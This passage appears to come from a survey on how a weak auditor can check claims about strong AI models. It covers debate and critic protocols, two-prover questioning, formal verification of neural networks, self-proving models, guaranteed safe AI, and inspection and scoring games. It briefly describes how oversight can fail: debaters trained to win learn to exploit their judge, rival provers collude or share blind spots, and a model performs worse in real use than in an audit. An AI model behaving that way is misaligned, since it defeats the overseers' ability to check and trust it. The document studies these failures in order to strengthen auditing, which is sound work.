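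*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when a critic helps a weaker judge. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, another copy of it acted as critic, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weighs right and wrong solutions equally, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference.

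The critic helped only when it spotted errors better than the judge did and the judge checked its claims. In one pairing where the critic failed to help, the judge did its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. A single critique brought nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit. On the coding problems, replacing the critic with a second advocate for the developer's side did not close the gap. Because there were only five pairings, these conditions are only a plausible hypothesis.

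People may benefit from debate more consistently than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments on unfamiliar scientific topics with 507 people, about half of whom were led to start with a false belief. After people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Reading a single advocate did not improve accuracy. When AI models were the judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that could be due to chance.

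An accuracy of 57.6 percent is still not far above the 50 percent a judge would get by guessing. With about 100 people per experiment on average, the margin of error is around ten points. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, was more accurate, at 65.3 percent. Debate probably helps people, but these verdicts are too unreliable for an auditor to use them to certify a dangerous model.

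### Who could play the rival?

A competing developer has the expertise, the computing power and a motive to find flaws. It could grade recorded answers without seeing the model's weights, although some transcripts would be too dangerous or commercially sensitive to share. False accusations would do little damage where the auditor can settle each one easily, but when the answer is less clear-cut, a competitor could waste a lot of the auditor's time.

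A second auditor is more likely to be honest, but it usually lacks resources too. It could match a developer's 2,000 short evaluations, but almost certainly not 3 million long agent tasks. Hiring a critic takes less money up front if the fee depends on finding an error that the auditor can confirm. Canetti and colleagues suggest that large rewards for exposing the other prover and harsh penalties for being exposed could keep both provers truthful, even if neither is honest by nature. They report that competing parties already use a related protocol commercially to check outsourced computations.

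Another AI model is probably the only rival cheap enough to check millions of answers. Before relying on one as a critic, an auditor can run the test that Elasky and colleagues recommend, which checks whether the critic spots errors better than the judge does alone and whether the judge verifies the critic's objections. Critics trained to win may also learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which debate training improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

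### Collusion and shared blind spots

In the protocol of Canetti and colleagues, the auditor checks an answer only when the provers disagree. If the developer and its rival submit the same false list, the auditor therefore accepts it. This could happen without a secret agreement, because competing developers might both prefer not to publicise a flaw that all their models share.

An auditor can protect itself by also checking some answers at random. If 2 percent of the answers in a list are false, about 150 private checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. But these checks use up much of the work the auditor saved by using a rival, and nearly all of it when the harm is very rare.

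Another defence is to question the experts separately. In the two-prover protocol that Hammond and Adam-Day tested, the provers share the same goal and may agree on a strategy beforehand, but they can't communicate once the questioning starts. The verifier can ask both about the same detail and compare their replies, as police do with suspects. In theory, this lets a weak verifier check a larger class of problems than debate does. But the protocol requires real isolation, which is hard to guarantee between companies that can talk to each other throughout a long audit.

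Separate questioning doesn't help if both experts honestly make the same mistake. If each misses 30 percent of flaws independently, there are only 9 percent that both miss, but if they miss the same flaws, the rival adds nothing. Two copies of one model are especially likely to miss the same flaws. The critics in the study by Elasky and colleagues were copies of the models they criticised, and they erred mostly by endorsing wrong solutions. An auditor can estimate the overlap by giving both experts the same planted flaws. If each misses 30 out of 100 and 25 of those are the same, the rival catches only five of the flaws the first expert missed.

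## Can a guarantee about behaviour be proved and cheaply checked?

A second expert may miss the same flaws as the first. A formal proof avoids this problem for any claim it covers, because every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule and a computer can check each one. So the auditor doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

The proofs in this section show that a model behaves correctly, in most cases on every input in some range, including inputs nobody has tried. They differ from zero-knowledge proofs of inference, which show which weights produced a particular answer. They suit an auditor with few resources because the developer must find the proof, which may take months of expert work or a great deal of computing power. The auditor only runs a checker, ideally a program so small that several people have read all of it.

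### Stating the claim exactly

A proof needs an exact claim, called a specification. For a neural network, this is usually a condition on the inputs and a condition that the outputs must then meet.

Suppose a tiny network controls a drug pump. It takes a sensor reading x, computes two neurons,

h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, x − 1),

and sets the pump's rate to y = h₁ − h₂. The specification is that for every reading from 0 to 2, the rate is at most 1.5.

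An auditor could test 1,000 readings without finding a violation, but the readings between them would remain unchecked. To cover them all, the auditor can pass the whole range through the network at once. When x is between 0 and 2, h₁ is between 0 and 2 and h₂ is between 0 and 1, so y must be between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the specification, because the calculation combines the highest value of h₁ with the lowest value of h₂, and no single reading produces both.

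Splitting the range at 1 solves the problem. For readings up to 1, the second neuron is zero, so y = x, which is at most 1. For readings above 1, both neurons are active, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1. The rate therefore never exceeds 1, as the specification requires. Once the developer has found where to split the range, the auditor only has to check two lines of algebra.

### What verification tools can do

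The best verification tools for neural networks also alternate between bounding and splitting. The number of cases makes this difficult. Each neuron of this kind is either active or zero, so a network with n of them has up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. A good tool avoids checking most cases individually by finding bounds that settle many at once.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a solver for checking neural networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle. At the time, networks with 300 neurons were a serious challenge. Katz and colleagues tested the solver on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Some of these checks took days, and some never finished.

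An annual contest now uses the same networks as a routine test, with a limit of 116 seconds per check (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The table also lists some of the other networks.

| Network | Weights | What the specifications cover |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | Stability within a region of states |
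| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | The same label throughout a box drawn around a sentence's paraphrases |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ten rules for the advice over ranges of aircraft states |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The same label when any pixel value changes by up to 1/255 |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The same label after small changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image |

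The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 94 percent of the problems in the main track (3,164 of 3,373). It proved that the specification held in 1,982 and found a counterexample in the other 1,182.

That is impressive, but it is a long way from auditing a leading language model. Llama 4 Maverick, the model used for FlashProve, has about 2,900 times as many weights as VGGNet-16. The vision transformers had to be shrunk to only two or three layers for that test. The specifications are also narrow. A typical one for an image classifier covers a single photograph and tiny changes to it, so proving it guarantees nothing about other photographs.

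The proof about the sentence classifier comes closest to a safety claim about a chatbot. One version of the classifier recognises when users ask whether they are talking to a machine, and another recognises requests for medical advice. But a separate language model first converts each sentence into numbers, and the proof covers only what the classifier does with those numbers. If a user rewords the question and the resulting numbers fall outside the box of values the proof covers, there is no guarantee that the classifier will recognise it.

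#### Trusting the tool

Anyone can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it. A verdict that the specification holds is much harder to check, and the tools sometimes get it wrong. Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one incorrect or unsupported result from eight of the 13 tools. The winning tool had one such result, while NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94.

Many tools analyse the network as if it computed with exact numbers, but the chip that runs it rounds them. A tool's verdict can therefore be wrong for the running network when an output is very close to the limit.

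The organisers hope eventually to require a checkable proof with every positive verdict. Until tools routinely supply one, an auditor has to trust the large, complicated program that produced the verdict. Running a second, unrelated tool would help, but the auditor would have to repeat the developer's work.

### Why some networks resist proof

Katz and colleagues also showed that verifying this type of network is NP-complete, so a method that is fast in every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. One of these is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether true-or-false variables can be set so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition has three alternatives, such as "A or B or not C".

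One of the competition's benchmarks consists of 3-SAT problems rewritten as networks, with 1 standing for true and 0 for false. The neuron max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c)) is 0 if the condition "A or B or not C" holds, and 1 if it fails. The network has one such neuron for each condition, and further neurons that detect any input other than 0 or 1. The specification is that no input made up of 0s and 1s meets every condition. A counterexample is therefore a solution to the 3-SAT problem, and a proof shows that there is no solution.

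Researchers long assumed that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. In October 2026, AI-based work from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted this assumption, known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. But *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new algorithms still take up to about 2^(c·n log log n/√(log n)) time, for some constant c, which is only slightly less than exponential. A 1990 conjecture that rules out much faster algorithms remains plausible.

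The discovery doesn't help anyone verify a network either. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates that no algorithm built like Anthropic's would beat the best existing ones on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

A single input can show that a specification is false, but a proof that it is true has to rule out a violation on every input. Most computer scientists believe that for some networks no short proof exists. A developer with more computing power can't help in those cases, because the proof would be too long for the auditor to read.

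These results are about the worst case, and a developer can train a network to be easier to verify, though this usually lowers its accuracy. In the competition's hardest set of image classifiers, one network trained this way labelled 83.5 percent of test images correctly. With up to 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN could certify that 66.0 percent would be labelled correctly under any change of up to 2/255 per pixel value. For changes of up to 8/255, a similar network was 57.2 percent accurate, and the tool could certify 35.5 percent.

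### Shorter proofs from understanding the model

Most of these specifications cover small neighbourhoods of inputs, whereas a system card usually reports a rate over a whole distribution. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove a claim about a whole distribution, a lower limit on a model's accuracy over all its possible inputs.

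Researchers trained 151 very small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the models were right on 99.92 percent of all sequences. The most direct way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) sequences. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations, and each extra number in the sequence means 64 times as many sequences to check.

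To find shorter proofs, the researchers first worked out how the models did the task. Each model gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to. The researchers also proved that if a one-layer model of this type gets certain simple sequences right, each with at most three different numbers, it must also get right the more varied sequences that combine them. A proof that checks only the simple sequences takes about 34 million operations, four million times fewer than testing every possible sequence, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3 percent.

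| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only the simple sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also replace groups of cases with their worst case | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up errors | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Approximate one part of the model, with a crude error limit | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

An auditor with the weights can run these calculations itself, so a shorter proof reduces its work. But each shortcut weakens the guarantee, because the proof has to assume that any detail of the model it leaves out does as much harm as possible. The shortcuts weakened the guarantee less when the researchers' simplified picture of a model was more accurate.

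These worst-case assumptions build up quickly. When Gross and colleagues approximated several of a model's matrices separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why small errors don't accumulate. This is a serious obstacle for large models, which have many layers in which errors could grow. Gross and colleagues suggest that it might help to replace worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens, an approach close to the Alignment Research Center's work on rare failures.

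Even on this small task, an auditor might learn more by sampling. A sample of 18,445 random tests would give a one-point margin of error for a model of any size. The 95.3 percent guarantee holds with certainty, but it still allows errors on almost 800,000 of the 16.8 million sequences, so, like sampling, it can't rule out rare failures.

Later work has used the method partly to grade explanations of how a model works. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which cites follow-up studies by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues, presents it this way because a good explanation leads to a shorter proof and a tighter guarantee.

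### Models that prove each answer

Another option is to prove that individual answers are correct, without explaining the model. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to give an answer and then prove to a checking program that the answer is right. People write the checking program by hand and prove that it is unlikely to accept a wrong answer.

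As a test, Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove that its answer was correct. Suppose the model answers 53 for 212 and 159. It can show that 53 divides both numbers, since 212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53. It can also show that no common divisor is larger than 53, since any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide their difference, which is 53. A user can check this proof without knowing how the model found the answer.

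The soundness error, s, is the highest probability that the checking program accepts a wrong answer, for any question and any prover, however powerful. A model is β-self-proving if it has a probability of at least β of getting the program to accept its answer to a question drawn from a given distribution. Such a model must be right on at least β − s of those questions, which is 94 percent if β is 95 percent and s is 1 percent.

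Because β is an average over one distribution of questions, it may fall if the questions change, but s applies to every question. A user with unusual questions may therefore see more rejected answers, but the checking program still has at most a 1 percent chance of accepting each wrong answer. Evaluation awareness can't weaken this protection either, since a model that performs worse in real use than in an audit still has to get every answer past the checking program. Few other guarantees available to an auditor still hold when the questions in deployment differ from those in the audit.

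Amit and colleagues describe two ways to train such a model. It can learn to imitate records of successful proofs, or it can attempt its own proofs and learn from those that the program accepts. The second way resembles a method that developers now widely use to train language models on tasks with checkable answers.

The main limitation is that someone has to define a right answer precisely enough to write the checking program. This is possible for a very large class of mathematical problems, but nobody knows how to do it for questions such as whether advice is harmless. A correct answer can also be dangerous. If a model proved that a calculation needed for a weapon was right, the proof would make the answer more useful to an attacker.

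### Guaranteed safe AI

The pump's specification limits the rate for each sensor reading, but the patient's safety also depends on whether the sensor works and how much of the drug the patient can tolerate. To prove anything about the patient, the developer needs a mathematical description of the world outside the network.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose doing this for AI in general. Their approach has three parts:

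- a world model, which describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which provides a proof or another quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model

The guarantee can be a proof that the system always meets the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

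Dalrymple and colleagues mainly argue that testing can't provide enough confidence for dangerous systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare AI with civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. Better theory later helped bring the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of sufficiently dangerous AI to carry a burden of proof similar to the one in civil engineering.

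#### Is harm too vague to specify?

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge much of this objection. To specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, a developer would need a very detailed model of the world, because the same advice can help one person and hurt another. The developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then the auditor would need a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

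They reply that many systems need only a narrower specification. A self-driving car can have rules about lawful driving and collisions, and a system that designs medicines can have a limit on how dangerous its molecules may be. For broader concepts, a developer could use several specifications at once, or a logical formula in which neural networks interpret some of the terms.

The reply works well for narrow systems. For a general chatbot, though, using a network to define "harm" brings back much of the original problem. The proof would show that the chatbot never does anything the network classifies as harmful, but an auditor would still have to test how well the network identifies harm, and that testing has all the limits of sampling.

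#### Is the world too complex to model?

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers have known the practical limits of formal verification for decades, and that people should be extremely sceptical of promises of strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework only moves the problem, because the developer now has to convince everyone that the world model is accurate. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the approach, treats these two critiques as the most substantive.

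Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered a version of this objection. A world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose it is wrong with probability at most 0.001 at each step. A plan proved safe in the model then has at least a 90 percent chance of being safe over 100 steps (0.999¹⁰⁰), but that guaranteed minimum falls to about 37 percent over 1,000 steps. The model can also represent human behaviour as a set of things people might do, and the proof then has to cover all of them.

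Second, an AI system would need to predict the world well to carry out a complicated and dangerous plan, so if such systems are possible, accurate world models should be too. Third, every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

The third reply is the strongest, because an auditor can challenge a written assumption more easily than an unspoken one. The second is less helpful, because even if an accurate model of the world exists, a weak auditor still has to confirm that it is accurate, and no small program can do that. Hatfield-Dodds is therefore right that the proof moves the problem, and how much this helps depends on what has to be modelled. Engineers have good models of how an aircraft responds to its controls, but nothing comparable for how millions of people will use a chatbot's advice.

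Even a perfect model of physics would lack some facts. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that whether a molecule is toxic depends on details of human cells that the laws of physics alone don't determine.

### What AI-written proofs change

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that formal proofs were often hard to produce even for fairly simple programs, and hoped that AI would make this easier. AI has largely made proofs easier to produce in mathematics. In 2026, AI systems produced machine-checked proofs far too long for a person to read, and Anthropic's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis included a version in Lean.

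AI has also made verification tools easier to build. Two people at Stony Brook University had Claude write Vibecheck over two months, and it came second in the 2026 competition. It settled 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, with no recorded errors.

This mostly reduces the developer's costs. As with FlashProve's Lean proofs, someone still has to read the statement and decide whether it expresses the intended claim. This is manageable for a theorem about 3-SAT, because mathematicians agree on what a formula and a running time are, but deception and harm have no agreed definitions. AI can draft specifications too, but a proof of a draft is of little use if the auditor can't tell whether the draft captures the intended meaning.

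Even a precise and correct theorem can guarantee less than it seems to. The refutation shows that an algorithm beats exponential time on large enough inputs. For one version of the problem, Majdoddin calculates that even an improved form of Anthropic's algorithm becomes faster than the best existing ones only at about 2⁴²⁰ conditions, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A theorem about a model's safety could likewise be correct but apply only to situations far from any that users will meet.

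Proofs that take less work are most useful where a precise specification already exists, as it often does for the ordinary software around a model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes work on building systems from small verified components, starting with the hardware, and on converting some of what a model has learned into verified code. Such conversion might work for steering a rocket, which a physicist could write as a program, but probably not for recognising one's mother, which people can do but can't explain.

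A sandbox is a good candidate for such a proof. The rule that no program inside it can change a file outside it is precise and doesn't refer to the model. A proof of that rule would hold whatever the model wrote, even if nobody understood how the model worked. An auditor could check the proof with few resources, but would also need to confirm that the developer runs the same software that the proof describes, on hardware that behaves as the proof assumes.

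## How much checking makes honesty the developer's best policy?

Most safety claims are too broad or vague for a formal proof, and an auditor can seldom check all of them by other means. But it can try to make false claims unprofitable, so that the developer expects to lose by lying even if some lies would go undetected. Tax authorities do this by examining a small share of returns and fining the people they catch cheating.

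### The honesty condition

Suppose that overstating a model's safety brings the developer a gain of b, perhaps from an earlier release. The auditor checks the claim with probability p, and a check exposes a false claim with probability d. If that happens, the developer forfeits b and loses a further F in fines, contracts and reputation. The expected value of a lie is

(1 − pd)b − pdF = b − pd(b + F).

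Honesty brings neither the gain nor the loss, so it pays at least as well as lying when

p ≥ b/(d(b + F)).

If b is $10 million, F is $90 million and d is 0.5, then p = 10/(0.5 × 100) = 0.2, so the auditor has to check one claim in five.

Poor detection quickly makes this impossible. The last row of the table uses the 1.4 percent detection rate that Egler and colleagues measured for an agent limited to querying the models.

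| Chance that a check exposes a lie | Checking rate needed if F is $90 million | Smallest F that works if the auditor checks every claim |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11% | $1.1 million |
| 50% | 20% | $10 million |
| 10% | 100% | $90 million |
| 1.4% | Impossible | $704 million |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a similar case for companies that handle personal data in India. Complying costs 100 million rupees a year, and a company that doesn't comply risks a fine of 2.5 billion rupees and a reputational loss of 1 billion. Compliance then pays if the chance that a breach occurs and is detected is above 2.9 percent. The book concludes that the regulator's ability to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine. That seems even more likely for AI audits, where detection is uneven.

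Honest claims can also cost more to prepare, because the developer has to run the evaluation. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) includes this difference in its version of the condition, though its formula mistakenly swaps the two costs. If an honest evaluation costs $5 million more than a made-up one, the required checking rate in the example rises from 20 to 30 percent.

False alarms weaken the incentive further because they punish honest developers too. Suppose a false alarm also costs the developer $90 million. If 10 percent of checks on true claims produce a false alarm, the auditor has to check 24 percent of claims. At 45 percent, even checking every claim isn't enough. In the UK sandbagging game, the auditors wrongly suspected all three benign models, and an audit that unreliable would give a developer little reason to be honest.

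### Why a larger penalty may not reduce lying

The honesty condition treats the checking rate as fixed, but an auditor with a limited budget chooses how often to check. Game theorists have studied this choice since the Cold War. Dresher's *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962) works out how to allocate a limited number of inspections among events, such as tremors, that might be secret nuclear tests. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys the many later applications.

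In the simplest version, the developer decides whether to lie and the auditor decides whether to check, without seeing each other's choice. A check costs the auditor c, and catching a lie earns it a reward of R. If the developer were always honest, the auditor would save money by never checking. The developer would then start lying, which would make checking worthwhile again. Neither side can settle on one action, so the equilibrium has both choosing at random, at rates that leave the other side indifferent:

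- The auditor checks at the rate b/(d(b + F)), which makes lying and honesty equally profitable for the developer.
- The developer lies at the rate c/(dR), which makes the auditor's expected reward for a check equal to its cost.

The penalty F affects how often the auditor checks but not how often the developer lies. Suppose that a check costs $1 million, catching a lie earns the auditor $20 million, and the other numbers are as before. The auditor checks 20 percent of claims, and the developer lies in 10 percent of them. If the government raises the penalty from $90 million to $190 million, the auditor needs to check only 10 percent of claims, and the developer still lies in 10 percent. Because there are fewer checks, the share of all claims that are false and escape detection rises slightly, from 9 to 9.5 percent.

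Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, find the same pattern in a model of AI training where one AI system solves problems and another decides whether to audit the answers. In equilibrium, how often the solver behaves well depends only on the auditor's rewards and costs. The equilibrium isn't stable, so the researchers adjust the rewards during training.

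In the example, halving the cost of a check cuts the lying rate from 10 to 5 percent. Raising the detection rate from 50 to 80 percent instead cuts it from 10 to about 6 percent.

The result also changes if the inspector keeps the fines. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, analyses ticket inspections on Munich's public transport. If a fare is €3, the fine €60 and a check costs €1.50 per passenger, the operator checks 5 percent of passengers and 2.5 percent travel without a ticket. Doubling the fine halves both rates, because each fare dodger caught now earns the operator twice as much. In theory the fines should exactly pay for the checks, but in 1997 Munich's inspectors reportedly brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors, much as a developer might recognise an auditor's account.

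Some evidence suggests that penalties deter more than the basic theory predicts. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) attributed the deterrent effect they found in two laboratory experiments to people's limited ability to think through their opponent's response. In *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) simulated populations in which people copy more successful neighbours. Large penalties often eliminated cheating in these simulations because of chance fluctuations that the standard theory leaves out. But the penalty stopped mattering when inspectors were very rare, which is probably the more relevant case for AI.

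The paradox depends on the auditor checking less when lying becomes less attractive. A public body with a fixed budget might not do that, but a government that introduces heavy fines could easily decide that it needs fewer auditors.

### Announcing the checking rate

An auditor does better if it can commit to a checking rate in advance. Suppose the auditor in the example publicly commits to checking 21 percent of claims. Lying now loses money on average, so the developer is always honest. The auditor does almost the same number of checks as before, but the lying rate falls from 10 percent to zero. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) proves this advantage for a broad class of games and credits the idea to a 1966 paper by Maschler.

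As with spot checks, the auditor should announce what share of claims it will check, but not which ones. *TensorCommitments* (2026) describes a way to check a model's computation layer by layer, in which choosing the layers at random works even against a cheater who knows the odds of selection.

Once the auditor has committed, larger penalties are useful again because they let it check less without encouraging lies. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) prove in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* that, in a general model of false reporting, raising penalties or lowering the cost of audits can never make the auditor worse off. The auditor in their model also sets a separate checking rate for each kind of report. By the honesty condition, a false claim worth $10 million would need a 20 percent checking rate, and one worth $30 million would need 50 percent.

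The commitment is hard to keep because, once the developer is honest, checks never find anything and quietly skipping them saves the auditor money. Von Stengel describes an inspector who uses a "roulette wheel", a random device whose odds the other side can verify. An auditor could do this with a public random value, as in the shared test sets of Couteau and colleagues, and publish a record of the checks it made. Many real audits have no such arrangement. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), which models audits of whether AI companies have removed data from their models, assumes no commitment because audits are commonly unannounced and undisclosed.

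#### When the developer can count the checks

Committing works less well if the developer can see that the auditor has run out of checks. Suppose a developer releases four models a year and would lie about at most one of them, gaining $10 million if it isn't caught and paying a $90 million penalty if it is. The auditor can afford one check a year, which always exposes a lie about the model checked. By von Stengel's formula, the auditor should check the first release with probability 1/13. If it still has its check, it should check the second with probability 1/12, the third with probability 1/11, and the fourth with certainty.

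The auditor therefore saves its check for the last release in 10 years out of 13. In the other three, the developer sees that the auditor has used its check and can lie about a later release without being caught, so a lie succeeds in 23 percent of years.

An auditor with a more flexible budget could check each release independently with a probability just above 10 percent. This would deter every lie and take about 0.4 checks a year on average, although the auditor would need more than one check in about one year in 20. The auditor could also hide whether it has used its check, so that each release would face a 25 percent chance of a check, more than enough to deter lying. Hiding this is easier for an auditor that works from stored records than for one that has to ask the developer for access each time.

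### Paying for an accurate number

An auditor can pay the developer according to how accurate its claim turns out to be, instead of punishing lies. *Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) introduced proof systems based on this idea. A rational proof only has to make the truth the prover's most profitable answer, whereas an ordinary interactive proof has to withstand any prover, however malicious.

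Suppose the developer reports that a share r of its model's answers are useful. The auditor draws one answer at random and grades it as x = 1 if it is useful and x = 0 if it isn't. It then pays the developer

1 − (x − r)².

If the true share is q, the expected payment is

1 − q(1 − r)² − (1 − q)r² = 1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)².

The developer's report affects only the last term, which is zero when r = q and reduces the payment otherwise. So a developer that wants the largest expected payment will report the true rate, even though the auditor grades only one answer. Statisticians call a payment rule with this property a proper scoring rule. This one is a rescaled version of Brier's rule, which Azar and Micali use.

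They apply the scoring rule to problems that look far too hard for a weak verifier. Suppose the verifier wants to know how many of the 2⁶⁰ ways of setting 60 true-or-false variables satisfy a logical formula. The prover states the number in a single message, and the verifier tests one random setting and pays the prover according to the rule. If widely held assumptions in complexity theory are correct, no ordinary proof with a single message can do the same for every such problem.

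#### Why small lies are cheap

The weakness is that a lie of size Δ reduces the expected payment by only Δ². Overstating a rate by three percentage points costs the developer 0.03² = 0.0009 of the maximum payment, or $900 if the maximum is $1 million. If claiming 80 percent instead of the true 77 would bring in $10 million in extra sales, the auditor would have to raise the maximum payment to about $11 billion to make the lie unprofitable.

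Even a very large payment may not eliminate small lies. Suppose overstating by Δ earns the developer $10 million × Δ, or $100,000 per percentage point. If the maximum payment is S, the developer maximises $10 million × Δ − SΔ² by choosing Δ = $5 million/S. When S is $500 million, the developer overstates by one percentage point. Doubling S halves the overstatement, but no finite S reduces it to zero.

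Luck would also affect the payment far more than honesty. If the true rate is 80 percent and S is $500 million, an honest developer receives $480 million if the sampled answer is useful and $180 million if it isn't. Misreporting the rate by one point would reduce its payment by $50,000 on average. The auditor can reduce the effect of luck by averaging the payment over many sampled answers, but an auditor who grades thousands of answers can estimate the rate directly and doesn't need the developer's report.

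Honesty takes the largest penalties to enforce when a small lie is enough to win approval. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) simulates 500 cases in which a company declares how customers use its AI system, and a regulator decides whether to certify the system based on that declaration. Without a penalty, the company told the truth in 2.4 percent of cases. With a scoring-rule penalty, truth became the company's best policy in the typical case at a penalty of just 1.33 on the paper's scale. But a tenth of cases needed at least 13.8, and one needed 939, because a slight distortion was enough to obtain the certificate.

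The paper argues that the regulator can tolerate these lies if they hide few extra failures. At a penalty of 10, the rate of unsupported certification was 0.21 percent, almost the same as with truthful declarations. That is reassuring for ordinary failures, but less so if the threshold separates a safe model from one that could help build a weapon.

### Rational proofs with very cheap checks

Later work also assumes a self-interested prover and reduces the verifier's work further. *Rational Sumchecks* (Guo, Hubacek and colleagues, 2015) extends an earlier scheme to every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time, the usual standard for feasible computation. The verifier takes less time than it would need to read the input. *How to Make Rational Arguments Practical and Extractable* (Campanelli, Ganesh and Gennaro) presents a version meant for real computations on common hardware. Its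 verifier's work grows only with the logarithm of the input's size. This scheme is a rational argument, meaning that it assumes a prover with limited computing power.

Ordinary proofs can't be checked with this little work. Suppose the question is whether a string of about a million bits contains an odd number of 1s. Changing any single bit changes the answer, so a verifier who reads only a few bits can't reliably reject a false claim.

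A rational verifier can accept a small chance of catching the lie. It can use the random halving from the protocol of Couteau and colleagues, but have the prover state "odd" or "even" for each half instead of a total. For 2²⁰ bits, this takes 20 steps. If the first answer is false, at least one of the two halves must also have a false answer, so at each step the verifier has at least a one-half chance of picking a half with a false answer. It therefore catches the lie with a probability of at least 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

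If the prover loses its fee when caught, lying only slightly lowers its expected income. An outside gain of $100 would make the lie profitable unless the fee were more than about $105 million. Chen, McCauley and Singh (2018), in *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees*, therefore design protocols around the minimum amount that a prover loses by lying. For some problems, they can keep this minimum constant however large the input is. An auditor considering a rational proof should compare it with what the developer could gain from the false claim.

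### When the assumptions fail

All these schemes require the auditor to know roughly how much a developer would gain by lying, and few outsiders can estimate the value of releasing a model some months early. In the first example, checking 20 percent of claims was enough to deter a lie worth $10 million to the developer. If the real gain is $50 million, the auditor needs to check 71 percent of claims, and above $90 million even checking every claim isn't enough.

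The developer also has to believe that it will pay the penalty. It could post a deposit, as providers do in *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking outsourced AI training. The penalty there can't exceed the deposit, so the deposit has to be large enough to outweigh the gain from cheating. If the developer expects to deal with the same auditor or customers again, losing their trust adds to the penalty.

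The auditor also needs a reason to find faults. An auditor that hopes for another contract from the developer may lose it by reporting them. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, argue that if auditors were paid only for the faults they find, companies would adapt their behaviour to how much effort auditors make, which would discourage auditors from developing better methods. They propose that governments pay auditors by default and withhold the payment when an auditor misses a fault it should have caught. This works only if someone discovers the missed fault, but a government could plant some faults itself so that it would know when an auditor missed them.

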